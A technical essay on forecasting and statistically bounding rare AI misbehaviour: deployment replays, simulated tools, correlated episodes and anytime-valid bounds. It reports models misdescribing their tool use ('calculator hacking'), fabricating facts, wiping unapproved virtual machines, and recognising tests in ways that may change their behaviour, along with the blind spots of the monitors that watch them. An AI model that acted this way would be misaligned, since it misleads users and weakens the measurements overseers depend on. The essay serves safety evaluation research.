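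| Category (per 100,000 replies) | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay was not significantly more accurate overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The second figure overstates the replay's advantage, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong where the rate changed a lot, and nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be.

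The scoring rule matters here too. If K of N real replies contain the misbehaviour, a forecast p scores

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and the lower score wins. Common categories dominate the average. Fabricated facts moved the comparison about 700 times as much as self-harm did, so the overall result says very little about the rarest categories, which are the closest thing in the study to a catastrophic action.

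OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its replay's estimates were off by a median factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The replay gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming that rates would not change was never wrong by much more than a factor of five.

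A confidence bound would not have caught the forecast's error, because it allows only for chance in the sample and the error had another source. If the replay covered about 200,000 replies, as the number of GPT-5.2 conversations suggests, the forecast rests on about three cases and the 95% upper bound is 3.9 per 100,000, one-ninth of the real rate.

### Splitting the error

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different prefixes, or because the replay setup differs from the production system. Williams and colleagues call the second problem one of *environment fidelity*. To separate the two, they waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and replayed it on its own conversations. Write r(X → Y) for the rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y, and r(X) for X's real rate. Then

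r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

Only the prefixes change in the first factor on the right, so it measures prefix shift. The second compares GPT-5.4 in the replay with GPT-5.4 in production on the same kind of traffic, so it measures environment fidelity. The factors can cancel, so a forecast may be accurate despite two errors.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their replay generated replies through a different software pipeline from the production system. They have since fixed this mismatch. This is encouraging for ordinary misbehaviour, because engineers can repair a pipeline more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the successive GPT-5 models let users do broadly similar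 things. A release that gave the model a new power, such as control of a user's bank account, could shift the prefixes much further.

A developer can run part of this check before release by replaying the old model on its own traffic. For harassment, the replay estimated GPT-5.2's rate at 37.6 per 100,000, when the real rate was 56.0, and GPT-5.4's at 36.5. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two replay rates (36.5/37.6) predicts 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. The correction assumes that the replay distorts both models' rates equally, and it makes the forecast for sexual content worse.

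Rates also drift while a model is in use. In the typical category, rates varied more within one release than between adjacent releases, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) explain some of this. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent traffic.

Checking a forecast after release also requires the measurement method to stay the same. In the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation pipeline. Keeping a copy of the old pipeline would have avoided this.

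### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent is harder, because a single reply may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Testers often can't recreate these as they were during the original run, and giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm they want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, and gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, compared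 with the 50% expected from guessing.

That is an average over mostly routine work. If the simulator responded implausibly to one command in a thousand, the average would hardly change, but that response might come when an agent tries to delete a production database.

OpenAI has used the method for several releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay predicted more severity 3 actions, which are those a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size in its internal traffic. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines, but it could not find them and wiped three others.

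OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later comparison covering 54,218 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at severity 4, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Astra's severity-4 rate is about 1 in 18,000 tasks, if the tasks are independent and the monitor misses nothing.

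The second condition is doubtful. When OpenAI tested an earlier version of the monitor for its GPT-5.5 system card, it removed the description of each known category in turn to imitate a new kind of misbehaviour. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severity-3 cases at severity 3. The bound also applies to use by OpenAI's staff at work, and the company warns against reading the results as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

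### Signs of being tested

Replayed conversations contain few of the cues that make an ordinary test recognisable. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2, using its real traffic, a replay of that traffic and a set of conventional tests.

| Share of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
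| The model writes in its reasoning that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The labelling model relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Its false alarms in real use mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

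This comparison replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, and the new model might notice. OpenAI found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's replayed Codex tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. These figures are not strictly comparable because the original traffic came from a mix of models. OpenAI puts more weight on the results from a judge model, which mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. Still, a low rate of test awareness in one model does not mean the next model's rate will be low, and a model that recognises the replay may behave better in it than in real use.

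### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators cannot see private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The correlation between predicted and real rates fell to 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. In the main study's comparison over three models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data.

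WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although nothing like it existed when people wrote them. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most related to agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Although WildChat is a reasonable source for comparing chatbots, it is poorly suited to bounding what an agent does with administrator credentials.

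### Rare events and long episodes

OpenAI puts the detection floor of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If an event occurs at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no event, and a sample with no events only supports an upper bound of 1 in 67,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Showing that its rate is no higher than that would take 30 million replies without a failure, so for the rarest events testers need methods that make the event more common in the sample and then correct the estimate for that increase.

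The lowest detectable rate is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. In their check of real GPT-5.4 traffic, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new type once it appeared ten times. To keep the chance of missing any of up to ten new types to 5%, the expected count for each type has to be 20. That is a rate of 1 in 35,000 in 700,000 conversations, and it would be 1 in 10,000 in 200,000.

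The other main weakness is that the prefix records what the old model did. Suppose the new model saves an administrator password to a shared file in 1% of episodes, and in half of those episodes it uses the password several replies later to delete a database. The true rate of deletion is then 0.5%. If the old model never saved passwords, no prefix contains a saved password, and the replay shows no deletions at any sample size. A grader could flag the new model saving the password, but only if somebody had thought to look for that.

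In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is plausible for the categories they track, since most involve behaviour a model can complete in a single reply, but it is weak evidence about harm that takes many replies to develop. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also runs tests with simulated users who respond to the model's replies, because some problems emerge only over long exchanges. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates in these tests do not estimate the rates in real use.

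## Bounds when episodes are correlated

Even when a tester draws tasks from real use, the 3/n bound can be much too low because it assumes that episodes are independent. Ten thousand clean episodes provide less evidence if they are 50 runs each of 200 tasks, and even less if one engineer wrote all 200 tasks from the same template.

Episodes are usually correlated because tasks are repeated, and later runs of a task mostly give the same result as the first. Episodes from different tasks can also be correlated if the tasks share a template, because such tasks tend to leave out the same conditions. An agent that keeps notes between episodes can carry a habit from one to the next. Episodes may also share an environment, as at AISI, where agents found an access token that another run had left in public.

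Agents that talk to each other are a harder case. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of one model private briefs about how to divide a budget and let them talk for 30 rounds. Before and after, the copies answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Their answers shifted about 0.18 rating points per trait more than those of copies given the same briefs but no conversation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group should count as one observation. About three quarters of the extra shift also appeared when copies wrote alone for as long, and the main measure, how far the copies moved, is little evidence of how alike they became. The rule is still sensible because members of a group share a history and one agent's bad idea can reach the other seven.

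### Repeats of the same task

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike episodes of the same task are, from 0 (no more alike than episodes of different tasks) to 1 (identical). Let q be the elicitation probability of a randomly drawn task. If repeats are independent once the task is fixed, then

ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p)) ≈ E[q²] / E[q] when p is small.

The expression on the right is the chance that rerunning a task that produced the event would produce it again. If ρ is 0.1, about one event in ten would recur.

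With m runs of each task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the variance of the observed failure rate is multiplied by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the *effective number of episodes*, the number of independent episodes that would carry as much information. For 200 tasks with 50 runs each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 10,000 episodes carry as much information as about 1,700 independent ones. If no episode contains a failure, the 95% upper bound rises from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.8 × 10⁻³.

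The beta-binomial model gives a different answer. It assumes that elicitation probabilities vary across tasks according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β, so that p = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). At ρ = 0.1, α + β is 9. One task stays clean through 50 runs with probability

Π (from i = 0 to 49) (β + i)/(9 + i) ≈ exp(−9p × Σ 1/(9 + i)) ≈ exp(−17.4p).

The probability that none of the 200 tasks produces a catastrophic action is exp(−3,470p), which equals 5% when p is about 0.9 × 10⁻³. This bound on p is half the one from the design effect, for the same data and the same ρ.

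Both calculations are right, but the design effect describes the spread of the failure count, while the chance of seeing no failures depends only on how many tasks fail at all. In the beta-binomial model, a task that fails at least once in 50 runs fails 2.9 times on average, so the 10,000p expected failures fall on about 3,470p tasks. Most of these tasks fail once or twice, and a few fail ten times or more. The design effect is also an average number of failures per failing task, but it weights each task by its number of failures, which raises the average to 5.9. This weighting can never lower an average, so the design effect is conservative for rare events.

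The lower figure also assumes that failure rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, which we cannot check if we have seen no failures. If instead a small share of tasks fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, ρ is still 0.1 but the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻³. The design effect is the better choice unless there is evidence for a particular distribution.

| ρ | Effective number of episodes (design effect) | 95% bound from the design effect | 95% bound from the beta-binomial model |
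|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,700 | 4.5 in 10,000 | 3.7 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 18 in 10,000 | 8.6 in 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 640 | 47 in 10,000 | 19 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 390 | 76 in 10,000 | 33 in 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 265 | 113 in 10,000 | 64 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 150 in 10,000 | 150 in 10,000 |

The last row counts each task once. Its bound holds however the repeats of a task depend on each other, because a task that stays clean through 50 runs was also clean on its first, and the chance of 200 clean first runs is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The bound assumes that the 200 tasks are independent draws. If they came from 20 templates, the same reasoning would apply to one run per template, and the bound would be 14%.

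Running each task more often barely helps, because the design effect limits each task to the equivalent of 1/ρ independent episodes as m grows. At ρ = 0.1, 50 runs of a task are equivalent to 8.5 independent episodes, and 500 runs to 9.8. If the tester instead ran the 10,000 episodes on 10,000 independently drawn tasks, the bound would return to 3 in 10,000. The same limit applies when a tester asks one model to judge the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 for such judgements, which made ten of them equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgements.

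### Estimating ρ without any failures

We cannot estimate ρ from a test in which no catastrophic actions occur. Every outcome is zero, so the variance between tasks and the variance within them are both zero, and the estimate of ρ is zero divided by zero.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ for task success, which is far more common than catastrophic actions. They ran agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks. On GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, where it answered 6.6% of questions correctly. GPT-5 had a ρ of 0.63 on the same questions.

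Correlations this high greatly widen the margin of error. Mustahsan and colleagues give GPT-4o's accuracy on GAIA's easiest level as 22.7%, with a margin of 8.7 percentage points. If its 3,392 runs had been independent, the margin would have been 1.4 points. With the GAIA correlations, a test with 50 runs per task would have a design effect of about 16 to 39, so 10,000 episodes would give an estimate only as precise as 260 to 630 independent episodes would.

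Different tasks can resemble each other too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes 32.8% of the variation in agents' benchmark results to differences between tasks within a benchmark and 25.8% to differences between benchmarks. The second figure suggests that tasks from the same benchmark have a good deal in common, so even counting each task once may overstate the number of independent observations.

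A narrower claim can avoid the problem. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a set of 26 engineering tasks, reports a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for an agent's overall score when the tasks are held fixed and only the three runs of each are resampled. This interval describes how the agent would score if it repeated the same 26 tasks. A claim about real use also has to allow for how the score would vary with a different sample of tasks.

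None of these measurements gives the ρ of a catastrophic action, and it would be risky to use one in its place. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that when an event occurs because a score crosses a threshold, the correlation between events can differ from the correlation between scores. In one construction, two scores are equally likely to be identical or mirror images of each other. Their correlation is zero, but the events "this score is in the top 10%" have a correlation of 0.44. Noonan also used a language model to score 11,873 reading questions. Within paragraphs, the scores had a correlation of about zero, while the top-10% events had a correlation of 0.064.

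The correlation between failures may weaken or persist as the failures become rarer. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between the events that each exceeds a threshold is 0.32 at the 90th percentile and 0.18 at the 99th, and it tends to zero as the threshold rises further. For some other distributions, it levels off above zero. A tester who measures ρ on mild misbehaviour, where there are failures to count, doesn't know whether ρ will shrink towards zero or level off for catastrophic misbehaviour.

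Old failures are probably better evidence of ρ. Since ρ is roughly the chance that a failure recurs, a tester can collect failures of the same kind from earlier models, rerun those tasks and count the recurrences. In Anthropic's tests of Claude 2, about half of the responses to one failing prompt went wrong. The Anthropic model that mistook the real internet for a replica repeated the mistake in 75% of replays. Two cases are too few to determine ρ, but they suggest that 0.1 may be too low. For the example above, a tester could reasonably report a range from 18 to 150 in 10,000 and give the ρ used for each end.

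Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations of 3 to 100 results, in which questions came in groups of similar difficulty. They measured each method's coverage, which is how often its interval contained the true success rate. Clustered standard errors, the usual correction for groups, gave intervals that missed the true rate too often. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore the groups, also had the wrong coverage. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had its stated coverage at every size.

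This test favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated data came from the same model and priors that the method assumes. The true success rates were also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they were mostly far from the rates of interest here. Clustered standard errors do work badly for rare events, because they are zero when there are no failures, and the interval then has zero width, like the Wald interval.

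The Bayesian method does give a usable bound after a clean test, but the information about ρ then comes mostly from the priors. The priors that Bowyer and colleagues use put half their weight on ρ above 0.59. With 200 tasks and 50 clean runs of each, these priors give a 95% upper limit of about 80 in 10,000. A tester who expected weaker correlation would get a much lower limit from the same data, so the prior has to appear next to the result.

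### Episodes in sequence

When an agent keeps its memory, or works all week in one environment, each episode can affect the next. Klotz (1973), in *Statistical Inference in Bernoulli Trials with Dependence*, analysed a simple two-state model of such sequences. Every episode has the same overall probability p of containing the event, but an episode that follows a failure contains it with probability λ. If λ = p, episodes are independent, and if λ is larger, failures come in runs. For the overall rate to stay at p, an episode that follows a clean one must fail with probability (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). A clean record of n episodes then has probability

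(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ e^(−n(1 − λ)p).

Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − λ)).

After 10,000 clean episodes, the bound is 6 in 10,000 if λ is 0.5 and 30 in 10,000 if λ is 0.9. The approximation breaks down as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1, every episode has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − p regardless of its length, and the 95% bound on the rate is 95%.

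Like ρ, λ can't be estimated from a clean record. According to Klotz, the best unbiased test of independence in this model uses the number of runs of identical outcomes, and a clean record has one such run whatever λ is. The model also covers only the influence of one episode on the next. If an agent saves a password on Monday and misuses it on Friday, with clean episodes in between, λ does not capture the connection.

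Failures in Klotz's model come in runs of average length 1/(1 − λ). Extreme value theory has a general version of the same correction, which uses the *extremal index* θ, a number between 0 and 1. If a long sequence is expected to contain τ extreme values, the chance that it contains none approaches e^(−θτ), and the extremes come in clusters of average size 1/θ (*Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, 2020). Replacing τ with np gives an upper bound on p of 3/(nθ), and for Klotz's model θ = 1 − λ.

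The average cluster size is enough here. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) explains that, if dependence fades over long stretches, any limiting pattern of extremes consists of clusters scattered at random. A clean record means that no cluster occurred, so for a given average, it makes no difference whether the clusters would all have been medium-sized or mostly small with a few huge ones. In the beta-binomial example, the 2.9 failures per failing task play the same role as the average cluster size, since 10,000 divided by 2.9 is about 3,470.

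When a test has produced failures, θ can be estimated by dividing the number of clusters by the number of extremes (here, failures). *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes this early method. The seven affected runs in Anthropic's security tests fell into four incidents, which gives a θ of 0.57. Using that value for a later test of similar design with no failures would raise the bound by a factor of 1.75. An estimate from four clusters is very rough, though, and someone has to judge which failures belong to the same cluster.

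θ is not always the reciprocal of the average cluster size. Abadi, Freitas and Freitas (2018) constructed processes for which this relationship fails in *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index*. θ is also difficult to define for a process that changes over time, as an agent does when its developer updates it during a test.

### When the assessor only suspects dependence

All of these formulas need a value for ρ or λ. An assessor may have good reason to think that episodes are independent without being certain of it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) show how much this doubt can matter for safety-critical software.

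Their method is *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Few assessors could justify one. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only a few statements about the prior, and the result is the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with them.

In the second paper, the assessor states the following before testing starts:

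- a floor that the failure rate cannot lie below, which may be zero
- a confidence γ that the rate meets an engineering goal ε, which is much stricter than the limit b that the assessor needs to demonstrate
- a probability φ that successive outcomes are positively dependent
- a probability that they are negatively dependent, which has almost no effect after a clean record

For a clean record, the worst prior puts the weight γ on a system that only just meets the goal, with a rate of exactly ε. It puts everything else on systems with a rate at the limit b. Among those, a share φ of the total weight goes to a system with λ = 1. The lowest confidence that the rate is below b is then approximately

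γe^(−nε) / [γe^(−nε) + (1 − γ − φ)e^(−nb) + φ(1 − b)].

In Salako and Zhao's baseline example, the assessor is 75% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. With φ set to 5%, the formula gives these results.

| Clean episodes | Independence certain | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, but the system may have no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
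| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | above 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | above 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | above 99.9% | below 0.1% | 94% |

With a 5% doubt about independence, confidence rises to about 90% and then falls, even though no episode has failed. A system that only just met its goal would be expected to fail about three times in 300,000 episodes, so a clean record of that length is unlikely for it. The bad system with λ = 1 stays clean forever after a clean first episode, so a longer clean record is stronger evidence for the bad system over the one that just meets its goal.

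In real tests, more ordinary problems can have a similar effect to λ = 1. The tasks may all be easy, the detector may be unable to detect the failure, or the task generator may never produce the dangerous conditions. Kaur adds that a model may adopt a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, and the whole test then provides evidence only about that strategy. In each case, more clean episodes of the same kind don't help.

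The last column of the table corresponds to Salako and Zhao's nuclear example. A reactor protection system can be simple enough to contain no faults, and their assessor is 70% confident that this one has none. A faultless system can produce a clean record of any length, so confidence never falls. But it levels off at γ/(γ + (1 − b)φ), because no amount of testing can distinguish a faultless system from a bad one with λ = 1. The limit of 1 in 10,000 was a target for a hardwired backup in the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B power station. The software-based primary system had a target of 1 in 1,000. It would be hard to argue that a language model agent might have no faults, so the column headed "5% doubt" is the relevant one.

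Even a very small doubt about independence can make a bound much weaker. In another of Salako and Zhao's calculations, the system has passed 100,000 tests and the goal is again 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is certain of independence, the 99% bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to positive dependence, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

In their vehicle example, a few failures can allow a later clean record to raise confidence. The aim is to show that a self-driving fleet has fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, with an engineering goal 100 times stricter. As before, a record with no failures eventually lowers confidence. But if there has been an isolated fatal event, a long enough clean stretch afterwards raises confidence towards certainty. This is because with λ = 1, either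 every mile would have gone wrong or none would, so a mixed record rules that case out.

Each extra failure greatly increases the mileage required, and consecutive failures increase it more. But if the assessor began with at least as much confidence in positive dependence as in the goal, isolated failures leave the lowest confidence at zero however far the fleet drives.

### Are worst-case priors too pessimistic?

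Probably nobody believes the worst prior, which puts all its weight on a few exact values. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) itself describes such priors as degenerate. A coding agent that starts every episode on a fresh machine with no memory is very unlikely to fail in every episode or in none, and it seems unreasonable to let that possibility outweigh a million clean episodes.

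Salako and Zhao reply that the possibility is consistent with the assessor's own statements. If it is absurd, the assessor must know something that makes it so, and can add that to the statements. The more the assessor specifies, the closer the conservative answer comes to that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

This reply seems right, and it also shows that the tester should collect evidence for a ceiling on λ. If the assessor can justify a ceiling λ*, the constant term φ(1 − b) in the formula becomes roughly φe^(−n(1 − λ*)b), which shrinks as clean episodes accumulate. Confidence then keeps rising as long as (1 − λ*)b is greater than ε, meaning that runs of failures average fewer than b/ε episodes, which is ten in the baseline example. With a ceiling of 0.5, the lowest confidence after 100,000 clean episodes is 99.9%, compared with 85% without a ceiling.

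Wiping the machine and the agent's memory before each new episode is good evidence for a low ceiling on the correlation between episodes. It doesn't help if the detector misses failures or the task set leaves out the dangerous conditions, because those problems affect every episode. The tester has to address them separately, for instance by planting known failures to test the detector and comparing the tasks with real use.

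A worst-case prior can also be too optimistic if an assessor uses it for the wrong claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, shows that the worst-case prior depends on the claim. The prior that minimises confidence in a bound differs from the one that maximises the expected failure rate, and swapping them makes the system look safer than the evidence justifies, so the assessor has to find the worst-case prior separately for each claim. Some methods designed for adaptive testing need no prior and stay valid under any dependence, but they bound the average risk over the tests actually run, which may differ from the rate in real use.

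## Bounds when testers choose tasks as they go

Testers seldom run a fixed list of tasks. If an agent comes close to deleting a database, they write more tasks that involve databases, and if a week of testing turns up nothing, they may stop early. Such choices can invalidate a bound, because its 5% error probability is calculated as if neither the tasks nor the number of tests depended on earlier results. They also change what the tests measure, since a tester who looks for dangerous tasks learns how often the agent fails on those tasks, which may be far from its failure rate in real use. Statisticians can fully correct the calculation, but they can estimate the rate in real use from these tests only if the tester knows a good deal about how the tasks were chosen.

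### Stopping when the numbers look good

Suppose a tester wants to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This takes 2,995 episodes without a failure. If one failure appears, the tester continues to 4,742 episodes, where the Clopper–Pearson bound for one failure also falls below 1 in 1,000. After a second failure the tester continues to about 6,300 episodes, and keeps extending the test in this way until the last check, which allows five failures in about 10,500. Each of these six checks has a 5% error rate on its own, but an agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 13% chance of passing at least one of them. If the tester keeps extending the test without limit, the agent will eventually pass.

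A clean record is an exception, because the tester can end a clean run at any moment and still quote the bound 3/n. That bound can fall below the true rate p only if the first 3/p episodes are all clean, which has a probability of 5% no matter when the tester decides to stop. This holds provided that nobody discarded an earlier failure and restarted the count.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about letting results decide when to stop testing back to 1940, when the mathematician William Feller noticed the problem in studies of extrasensory perception. They also cite a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. The problem can be severe in comparisons of AI agents too. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated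 a leaderboard on which an evaluator watches an ordinary confidence interval and stops at the first favourable result. The evaluator announced a difference 61% of the time when there was none.

### Testing as a betting game

The repair is easiest to understand as a bet. A bookmaker believes that an agent fails with probability p₀ on every test. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against this belief at the bookmaker's odds. If p₀ is 1 in 1,000, a $1 bet that a test will be clean returns about $1.001 if it is and nothing if the agent fails. If the bookmaker is right, the average return is exactly $1, so the sceptic cannot expect to gain, whatever the stakes and whenever the betting stops.

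A sequence like the sceptic's fortune, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a *martingale*. If the expected next value is equal or lower, it is a *supermartingale*. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a sceptic who starts with $1 and never goes into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 at fair odds. To see why, let the sceptic stop on reaching $20. The expected fortune is still at most $1, because every bet was fair. If the chance of reaching $20 were above 5%, that outcome alone would contribute more than 0.05 × $20 = $1. In general, *Ville's inequality* states that

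P(the fortune ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A fortune of $20 is therefore evidence against the bookmaker's claim with a 5% error probability, however often the sceptic looked at the results. The same argument works if the bookmaker claims only that the rate is *at least* 1 in 1,000, because bets on clean tests do even worse if the true rate is higher.

How soon the sceptic reaches $20 depends on the betting strategy. Betting everything on each test being clean reproduces the rule of three, but a single failure leaves nothing to bet with. A more careful sceptic bets as though the true rate were 1 in 10,000. The sceptic's money then grows by a factor of 0.9999/0.999 after each clean test and shrinks to a tenth after a failure. The sceptic can also put 50 cents into each strategy.

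| Strategy against "the rate is at least 1 in 1,000" | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stake everything on a clean test | 2,995 | Impossible |
| Bet as though the rate were 1 in 10,000 | 3,327 | 5,885 |
| Split the dollar between the two | 3,139 | 6,655 |
| Clopper–Pearson, with the number of tests fixed beforehand | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To survive a failure and be free to stop at any time, the careful sceptic needs 11% more tests if there are no failures and 24% more if there is one. That increase seems reasonable, as long as the tester picks the strategy before seeing any results.

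The sceptic's fortune is an example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester stops. When a hypothesis includes many possibilities, the sceptic can play a separate game against each on the same results, and the smallest of the fortunes at each point is an e-process. The sceptic can also play against every possible failure rate and, after each test, keep the rates against which the fortune has stayed below $20. This produces a series of intervals called a *confidence sequence*, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to halt agent runs that are going wrong, but it limits false alarms and does not estimate a failure rate.

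### A bound for any choice of tasks

So far the failure probability has been the same on every test. Now let p_t be the probability that the agent fails on test t, given everything that happened before it, including the tester's choice of task. Imagine a bookmaker who knows each p_t and offers fair odds, and a sceptic who always stakes everything on a clean result. After n tests the fortune is

M_n = 1/[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_n)] if the agent has never failed, and 0 if it has.

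Given the past, test t multiplies the fortune by 1/(1 − p_t) with probability 1 − p_t and by zero otherwise, so the expected factor is 1. A product of non-negative factors whose expected value is at most 1, given the past, is a supermartingale, as *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) sets out in a short lemma. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that M_n ever reaches 20 to 5%. Since 1/(1 − p) is at least eᵖ, a clean record makes M_n at least e^(p₁ + ⋯ + p_n). With 95% confidence, therefore, at every point during the test, either the agent has already failed or

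p₁ + p₂ + ⋯ + p_n < ln 20 ≈ 3.

The inequality holds even though nobody could play this game without knowing the p_t. The proof doesn't assume independence. The tester may choose each task based on earlier results, the agent may remember earlier episodes, and the test may end at any time. Dividing by n gives an upper bound of 3/n on the average of the p_t, called the *path average*.

A similar game gives a bound when some tests end in failure. If the tester chooses a number θ between 0 and 1 beforehand and sees K failures, the sum of the p_t is below (ln 20 + K ln(1/θ))/(1 − θ) with 95% confidence. With θ = 0.1, the limits are 3.3 after no failures, 5.9 after one and 8.4 after two. Freedman (1973) proved an early result of this kind in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, showing that the chance that few events occur while their conditional probabilities add up to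 a large total is exponentially small. Freedman also showed that if each conditional probability is small and their sum stays close to a constant a, the number of events nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean a. The chance of no events is then about e⁻ᵃ, which is 5% when a is 3.

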